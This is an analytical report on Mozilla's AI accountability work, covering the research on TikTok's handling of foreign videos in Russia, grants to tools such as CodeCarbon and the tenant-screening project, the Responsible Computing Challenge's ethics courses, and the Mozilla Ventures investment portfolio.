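Mozilla claims more for the research. Jayasuriya (2024), in *Impact Story*, wrote that it "was cited as evidence" when Congress called Chew to testify, and that TikTok changed its behaviour because of it. In its own statement about Congress, quoted in the same article, the team mentions only the senators' letter, which is the safer claim. The team agrees with Mozilla that the research changed TikTok's behaviour, and wrote that its reports "forced the platform to fix its policy". TikTok closed the upload loophole ten days after the first report, and the publicity may well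 have made it act sooner. But it kept the block on foreign videos, and closing the loophole left Russians with a frozen stock of mostly pro-war material.

The clearest result is that TikTok had to disclose a policy it had kept quiet. For $50,000, that is still a very good return.

Tracking Exposed, which was calling itself AI Forensics by mid-2023, received a second award in that year's cohort. Its tools were public but badly documented and hard to use, so this grant was meant to make them accessible to other researchers, particularly in the Global South. The group told Mozilla that the TikTok results had helped it raise money elsewhere.

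In 2023 AI Forensics and the German group AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about elections in Switzerland and two German states, and found factual errors in about a third of its answers. The next year AI Forensics estimated that Meta was catching fewer than 5% of undeclared political adverts in the European countries studied.

### Two smaller tools

Countering Tenant Screening, a project in the 2023 cohort led by Wonyoung So, examines the reports American landlords buy about rental applicants. Applicants seldom learn how the screening company assessed them, and they can't choose a different company. The project asks renters to donate their reports and describe what happened to them, then looks for patterns in how the algorithms work.

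The approach suits the problem, but people who have just lost out on a flat are more likely to send in a report than people who got one. Donated reports can therefore show what information a company uses, but they are a poor guide to how often it discriminates. Alotta and colleagues praised the project in 2023 without saying how many reports it had collected or what it had found about any particular company. An audit like this also needs a steady supply of new reports, which is hard to sustain on a one-year grant.

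CodeCarbon, from the 2024 cohort, has lasted better. It is a free software package that estimates how much electricity a program uses and the resulting carbon emissions, based on the local power supply. A developer can use it to compare two ways of training a model. The estimate leaves out emissions from making the hardware. By late 2025 developers in several countries were using it, and Mozilla had chosen the team for further support.

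### The Incubator

That support came from the Incubator, which Mozilla launched in November 2025 after a year in which it put new grant programmes on hold. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) describes a "valley of death" between a working prototype and a product that can sustain itself. The Incubator offers grants, coaching and introductions to funders, and tries to find each tool a community to use and help maintain it.

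Three of the first four teams had already received Technology Fund awards in 2024, for CodeCarbon, MethaneMapper and a tool that forecasts air quality in Asunción, Paraguay. The fourth was Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, whose tool EDIA lets people without technical training look for bias in large language models. EDIA is the only one of the four projects that audits AI systems for their effects on people.

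Choosing earlier recipients was sensible because the 2021 evaluation had found that few funders offered follow-on support, and a tool that has lasted through one grant is more likely to succeed than an untested idea. The Incubator now has a "Build" track for working technology and a more intensive "Sustain" track for the strongest Build teams. Birhane is one of the Incubator's four advisers.

Mozilla set aside $1 million for its next cohort, Democracy x AI. Ten projects get $50,000 each, and two of them will later get another $250,000 each. Applicants needed a working technology, but the rule on openness was fairly loose. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to its own researchers, a team could keep its code closed if it published open datasets, or could promise to open part of the code during the grant.

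Mozilla received 1,073 applications from 114 countries and chose ten teams, less than 1% of applicants. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort*, 44% of the applications concerned trust and accountability in institutions, and the auditing and governance of AI systems was among the most competitive subjects. The teams were due to start in June 2026 and have 12 months, so it is too early to judge their results.

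### The Responsible Computing Challenge

Mozilla's other large grant programme tried to influence the people who will build future systems. Mozilla launched it in October 2018, under the name Responsible Computer Science Challenge, with three other funders: Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. (Steven Azeka, who later led the programme, has mistakenly dated it to 2016.) Kathy Pham, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, led it jointly with Yoav Schlesinger of Omidyar Network.

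Pham thought universities usually taught ethics to computing students in a separate course, if at all, so students did not see it as part of the subject. She told Nazerian (2018) that ethics should be "one of the core tenets" of a degree, like algorithms or networking (*New Competition Wants to Bring Ethics to Undergraduate Computer Science Classrooms*). The Challenge therefore paid for changes to existing courses.

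The funders planned $3.5 million in prizes over two stages. Colleges could win up to $150,000 to develop and test an idea, and the most promising could then win up to $200,000 more to spread it. In the first stage, 19 judges awarded $2.4 million to 17 projects in 13 US states, at schools ranging from large universities to a community college, according to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*.

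In October 2023 a new US round gave $2.225 million to 15 projects, six of them at historically Black colleges or other institutions that serve minority students. This round also brought in the humanities, with courses on topics such as disability and computing and the history behind datasets. Mozilla Foundation (2023) put the programme's total awards over five years at $3.5 million, but the two US rounds alone come to more than $4.6 million. The lower figure may repeat the original prize budget.

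The Challenge also expanded to Kenya and India with help from USAID, the US government's aid agency. Nine Indian universities received $25,000 each in 2024. Those are the latest awards on record, and the programme seems to have stopped making new ones. USAID closed in 2025, and Mozilla's newer grants go through the Incubator.

### Inside the courses

At Georgia Tech and Georgia State, Ellen Zegura's team built its teaching around role play. In one exercise, students act out a policy debate about introducing self-driving buses. Another concerns a university that wants to use AI to assess applicants. Each exercise comes with background documents and talking points, and the team wrote training materials so that teaching assistants could run it without an ethics specialist.

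Washington University in St. Louis taught ethics through the mathematics in its introductory course. The course used cake cutting, a classic problem about dividing something fairly, and then a biased auction to show how a set of rules can be unfair. This comes closer to what Pham had in mind, because students have to understand the algorithm to see what is wrong with it.

The first grant recipients also helped write the *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook*, a guide for other teachers. Some of their colleges later paid for the work themselves. Northeastern University made two permanent appointments to continue its ethics modules, and Haverford College reorganised its introductory computing courses. These changes are probably the best evidence that the grants had a lasting effect on institutions.

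Mozilla usually gives the programme's reach as more than 15,000 students, 100 courses and 40 institutions. These numbers measure exposure, not whether the courses changed students' thinking. The student total is also doubtful, because in Mozilla Foundation's own summary of the first cohort, the University of California, Berkeley, alone claims 20,000. Harvard reports ethics modules in more than 40 courses, but it was already piloting that programme when the Challenge began, so Mozilla can take credit for helping it grow but not for starting it.

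### Do the courses change anyone?

A few of the colleges tried to find out what their courses achieved. In a study at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, all the first-year students covered the same basic material on bias, privacy and data collection, and one group also held discussions led by other students throughout the course. Students were fairly good at seeing how technology could harm people because of their race or gender, but found it much harder to decide who was responsible or what to do about it. Later, they tended to remember the issues closest to their own identity. The researchers saw some value in the peer-led discussions, but also found that any group discussion helped.

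This finding is useful for teachers but slightly discouraging for Mozilla, whose theory of change depends on graduates who will do something about a harmful product. These students were weakest at that step. The study compared two ways of teaching ethics, so it can't show how either group would have differed from students who had no ethics teaching.

The best evidence that ethics classes can affect conduct comes from outside computing. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of eating meat or of giving to charity. Each student read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers checked campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied eating meat, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%. It stayed at 52% in the charity group.

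So brief teaching can change what people do, at least for a while. But those students could act on the lesson at their next meal, by themselves and with almost no effort. A software engineer who objects to a hiring algorithm may have to persuade a manager, years after the course ended, and may not succeed.

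## What has Mozilla Ventures invested in, and does it serve accountability?

Mozilla Ventures, the impact venture fund Mozilla announced in November 2022, has invested in some of the startups that sell software for showing what an algorithm does. An engineer who objects to a hiring algorithm has a stronger case if the employer already pays for such software. But the fund also backs AI companies whose products have little to do with accountability, and they account for much of its recent activity.

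### The fund and its terms

According to Axios' *Mozilla launches $35 million venture fund* (2022), Mozilla set up the fund for startups up to Series A, usually the first large funding round after seed money. Mozilla (2023) described the fund's mission as "largely modeled" on the 2020 paper "Creating Trustworthy AI". But only one of the first three holdings was mainly an AI company, Secure AI Labs, which lets medical researchers work with patient data privately. The others were Block Party, a tool against online harassment, and heylogin, a password manager.

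Mohamed Nanabhay runs Mozilla Ventures with a partner, Adam Mullinax. Nanabhay came from the Media Development Investment Fund, which invests in independent news organisations, and had sat on the Mozilla Foundation's board. Surman is one of Mozilla Ventures' three directors, so his formal role is closer to its investments than it was to most of the grants. That doesn't show that he picks the companies.

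Surman told TIME (2022) that the fund first asks whether a company's product advances at least one principle in the Mozilla Manifesto, Mozilla's statement of values for the internet, without harming any of the others. It then looks at the founders, the market and the business, as any investor would. This is a fairly loose test for a fund modelled on the 2020 paper, because a company can pass by protecting privacy, for example, without making anyone accountable for what an AI system does.

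By late 2024 the fund had put $12.7 million into 45 companies, an average of about $275,000 each, according to Muhlheim and Plohman. That is roughly $6 million a year, well above Mozilla's average yearly spending on awards. Some of the companies had reached Series D, well beyond the early stages Mozilla had said it would invest in. In its launch essay Mozilla had also expected the fund to grow through partnerships with other investors, but two years later Mozilla was still the only partner.

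A grantee owes Mozilla the promised work, and usually an open licence, but gives up no ownership. A startup sells Mozilla shares, and Mozilla gets money back only if the company pays dividends or somebody buys those shares. Mozilla hopes the gains will replenish its reserves over 10 to 12 years for each fund, according to its *Summary Portfolio Strategy* (2025).

The founders and other investors profit too, and the product goes mainly to paying customers. Anyone can use a free audit tool, including people who distrust the company they are testing.

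Mozilla tries to protect its values through side letters, short agreements with founders that accompany the main investment contract. The strategy calls them a "lightweight tool" but doesn't set out their terms, so it is unclear what Mozilla could do if a company dropped its principles or sold itself to a buyer that didn't share them. A stake bought for $275,000 is unlikely to carry many votes.

Mozilla also discloses less about its investments than about its grants. It published the $50,000 limit on Technology Fund awards, for example, but declined to reveal what it paid for its stake in Fiddler. Secrecy is normal in venture capital, because competitors and later investors can infer what a company is worth from the price of a stake. As a result, outsiders can count the fund's accountability companies but can't work out how much of the money went to them.

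### What the AI companies sell

In *Backing bold ideas*, Nanabhay named Fiddler, Credo AI, Armilla AI, Lelapa AI and Flower among Mozilla Ventures' holdings in late 2024. Mozilla's *What we're building* (2025) added Union.ai, and the fund presented Galtea on its website the following March.

| Product | Company | Published details of Mozilla's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and explaining models | Fiddler | June 2023, amount withheld; joined a $30 million Series C round in January 2026 |
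| Governance and risk | Credo AI, Armilla AI | Holdings by late 2024 |
| Testing AI agents | Galtea | Presented in March 2026 |
| Training without pooling data | Flower Labs | Holding by late 2024 |
| African-language AI | Lelapa AI | Holding by June 2023 |
| Open infrastructure | Union.ai | Invested in 2025, presented in February 2026 |

Fiddler, a Silicon Valley company, sells monitoring software to businesses that already run AI models. A lending model, for instance, may get worse as the mix of loan applicants changes. Fiddler's software tracks the model's inputs and results so that staff can notice this. It also helps them see why the model made a particular prediction, which could reveal that it was relying on a proxy for race, such as postcode. This is probably the closest product in the table to an audit tool, although the company that runs the model does the checking.

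Credo AI's software covers a whole organisation rather than a single model. It helps a company track the rules that apply to its AI systems, the risks they pose and the controls meant to deal with them. Armilla AI offers insurance for AI, which is promising for accountability because an insurer that must pay for a system's mistakes has a financial reason to examine the system first, and can charge more for a dangerous one.

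Galtea tests whether AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, work reliably before developers release them. Mozilla learned of the company on a visit to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Reliability is only part of trustworthiness, because an agent can consistently act unfairly.

Flower Labs makes open source software for federated learning, a way to train a model on data that stays where it is. For example, several hospitals could each train a copy of the same model on their own patients' records. They would send only the changes to the model to a central server, which would combine them into an improved version and return it for another round. The hospitals never have to share the records, although someone may still be able to infer personal details from the changes. Mozilla is interested in Flower as a partner as well as an investment, and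 its strategy included plans for joint experiments in 2025.

Lelapa AI, a South African company, builds language models that work in African languages and need relatively little computing power. It treats language data as cultural property, and its licence is meant to ensure that the communities who supply the data benefit from it. Lelapa took the idea from Māori data sovereignty, the principle behind the licence that Te Hiku Media wrote for its recordings. Such a licence gives communities some power over AI developers, which is arguably a form of accountability, though different from auditing.

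Union.ai sells infrastructure built around Flyte, an open source program for running the steps of preparing data and training or using a model. Flyte is now a Linux Foundation project, so no single company controls it. Union.ai is one of many holdings whose main connection to trustworthy AI is openness. Others include Nous Research, Oumi and Answer.AI, a research lab that Mozilla Ventures (2024) announced as a new holding in April 2024. Mozilla's strategy also lists Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, among the fund's holdings.

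Some newer investments are harder to connect with accountability. Adaption, a lab that joined the portfolio by February 2026, released AutoScientist in May, which automates part of the work of teaching models new skills. Era makes a software platform for AI gadgets. Both companies may fit the Manifesto, but neither product is a check on AI.

### The case for buying shares

Surman argued in 2022 that many founders wanted to build ethical technology but struggled to find investors who shared their values. He blamed venture capital's pursuit of "profit at all costs" for data hoarding and untrustworthy AI. Mozilla had some evidence of demand, as hundreds of founders and teams had turned up for a small pilot programme it ran for startups a couple of years earlier.

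For accountability, the best reason to invest is that a supplier such as Fiddler receives, as part of its work, the company data that Raji's auditors struggled to get. A company can also correct a fault that its own software finds before outsiders notice it. Because Fiddler supplies many businesses, an improvement to its product can spread quickly. Nanabhay made this point in 2023, when he said Fiddler could have "an outsized influence on the ecosystem". A year's grant for an audit tool can't pay for the sales staff, security and customer support that a large company expects.

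The fund makes a separate argument for its open source holdings. In February 2026, it took part in a panel called "Capital Allocations as AI Governance" at the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi. Mozilla Ventures' *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) argues that investing only in closed systems leads to concentration and dependency, while investing in open ones produces systems that people can inspect.

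This is right, as Birhane's audit of LAION showed, but somebody still has to carry out the inspection, and Union.ai and Flower don't do that. The plan also relies on companies that Mozilla can't influence. Mozilla admits in its strategy that its approach would be "obsolete / outflanked" if the large American and Chinese developers stopped releasing open models and no public ones replaced them.

### Who pays for the checking

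The biggest problem with the accountability companies is that they work for the businesses they are supposed to check. Fiddler's customers decide whether to buy the software, which models to connect and whether anyone outside sees the results. If the software shows that a model discriminates, the customer can fix the model, ignore the finding or cancel the contract. The researchers who caught TikTok hiding foreign videos from Russians did not work for TikTok, and the company could not keep their findings private.

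Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those audits are still useful because the law requires large companies to have them, sets standards for the work and often makes the results public. An accountant who signs off on false figures can face a lawsuit. Little of this applies to a business that buys monitoring software voluntarily. The software could become much more valuable for accountability if a court or regulator could demand the records it keeps. The value of these holdings therefore depends heavily on regulation, another lever in Mozilla's theory of change, which a fund can't provide by investing more.

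Credo AI shows how close these relationships can become. At the New Delhi summit, it announced a partnership with G42, a large AI group in Abu Dhabi, to put AI governance into practice across the Middle East and the Global South. The two also published a joint guide to responsible AI. The partnership may well improve how G42 and its customers manage their systems, but Credo AI would now find it awkward to publish a damning assessment of G42.

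In his interview with TIME, Surman discussed investors' motives but not customers'. He wanted a fund that seeks "good returns" rather than enormous ones, which might spare a startup some pressure to put growth above everything else. Such a fund would not stop a startup's paying client from keeping bad results private.

The fund is also tiny. Its $35 million is only $5 million more than Fiddler raised in its latest funding round, and pledges at the New Delhi summit came to $200 billion, more than 5,000 times the size of the fund. Mozilla accepts that large technology companies have bigger assets, but says its own are meant to help a whole "ecosystem" grow. Surman had said much the same in 2022. He thought the world needed 100 or even 1,000 responsible technology companies, and hoped the fund would encourage other investors to back them.

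That is a sensible answer if Mozilla funds companies that other investors won't, or persuades those investors to follow. Fiddler is a poor example because it already had money from prominent venture firms (Insight Partners, Lightspeed and Lux Capital) and Amazon's Alexa Fund when Mozilla invested. Mozilla also took part in Era's $9 million seed round in 2026, but other firms led it. Both companies would probably have raised the money without Mozilla. It is more plausible that Mozilla's investment made a difference to a small African-language lab such as Lelapa, but outsiders can't check this without the terms and the order in which investors committed.

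### Results by late 2026

Mozilla Ventures made ten new investments in 2025, which took the total past 50, and it planned to expand in 2026. Fiddler is the clearest commercial success among the accountability companies. Mozilla Ventures invested in it again in January 2026 as part of the $30 million round led by RPS Ventures. Pindo, whose founder is a former Mozilla fellow, shows how wide the portfolio is. It provided a useful service in 2026 by helping a Rwandan bank launch a voice assistant in Kinyarwanda.

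The losses are harder to identify. Block Party suspended its Twitter tool in 2023 after Twitter began charging heavily for access to its data, which showed early on how easily a large platform can cut off a small company that depends on it. Neither Mozilla's annual report for 2025 nor the fund's home page, *Investing in founders that push the internet*, mentions a profitable sale, a failed company or a second fund. Some of the more than 50 young companies in the portfolio have probably failed. The strategy calls the present fund "Fund I", which suggests that Mozilla at least has another in mind. The first fund has a life of 10 to 12 years, so its final return may not be known until well into the 2030s.

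In November 2025 Mozilla brought 50 founders from 30 of the companies to its festival in Barcelona and published 16 essays from the meeting. According to Mozilla's *How founders are meeting the moment*, the founders saw fear as their main competitor, because managers feel safer buying from the biggest supplier. To win those customers, an open product needs dull features such as access controls and logs of who did what. The logs could also help an investigator later. But the essays are mostly about how to build a company, and founders are not the best judges of whether their own products have made AI more accountable.

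Five companies in the fund's portfolio attended the New Delhi summit: Credo AI, Fiddler, Holistic AI, Lelapa and Adaption. Apart from Credo AI's partnership and a website it launched for tracking AI policy, the fund's account consists largely of panels, interviews and social events. The United Nations also chose Vukosi Marivate of Lelapa as one of 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI, from more than 2,600 applicants, but this reflects Marivate's expertise much more than Mozilla's investment. The fund concluded that its portfolio was the best argument for investing in trustworthy AI, but a week of conference appearances is weak evidence for that claim.

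Mozilla publishes a "double bottom line" of targets for mission and money, but they cover only its own organisations. By 2028, it wants all its operating organisations to have a leading AI product that advances the Manifesto, up from 40% in 2025. It also wants revenue from sources other than search to grow by 20% a year. Mozilla says it applies the same framework when it invests in others, but the only figure its annual report gives for the startups is the number of holdings. A better measure for a company like Fiddler would be how many harmful faults its customers found using its software and how many they then fixed. Fiddler's customers would have to agree to release those numbers, and few businesses want to publicise their mistakes.
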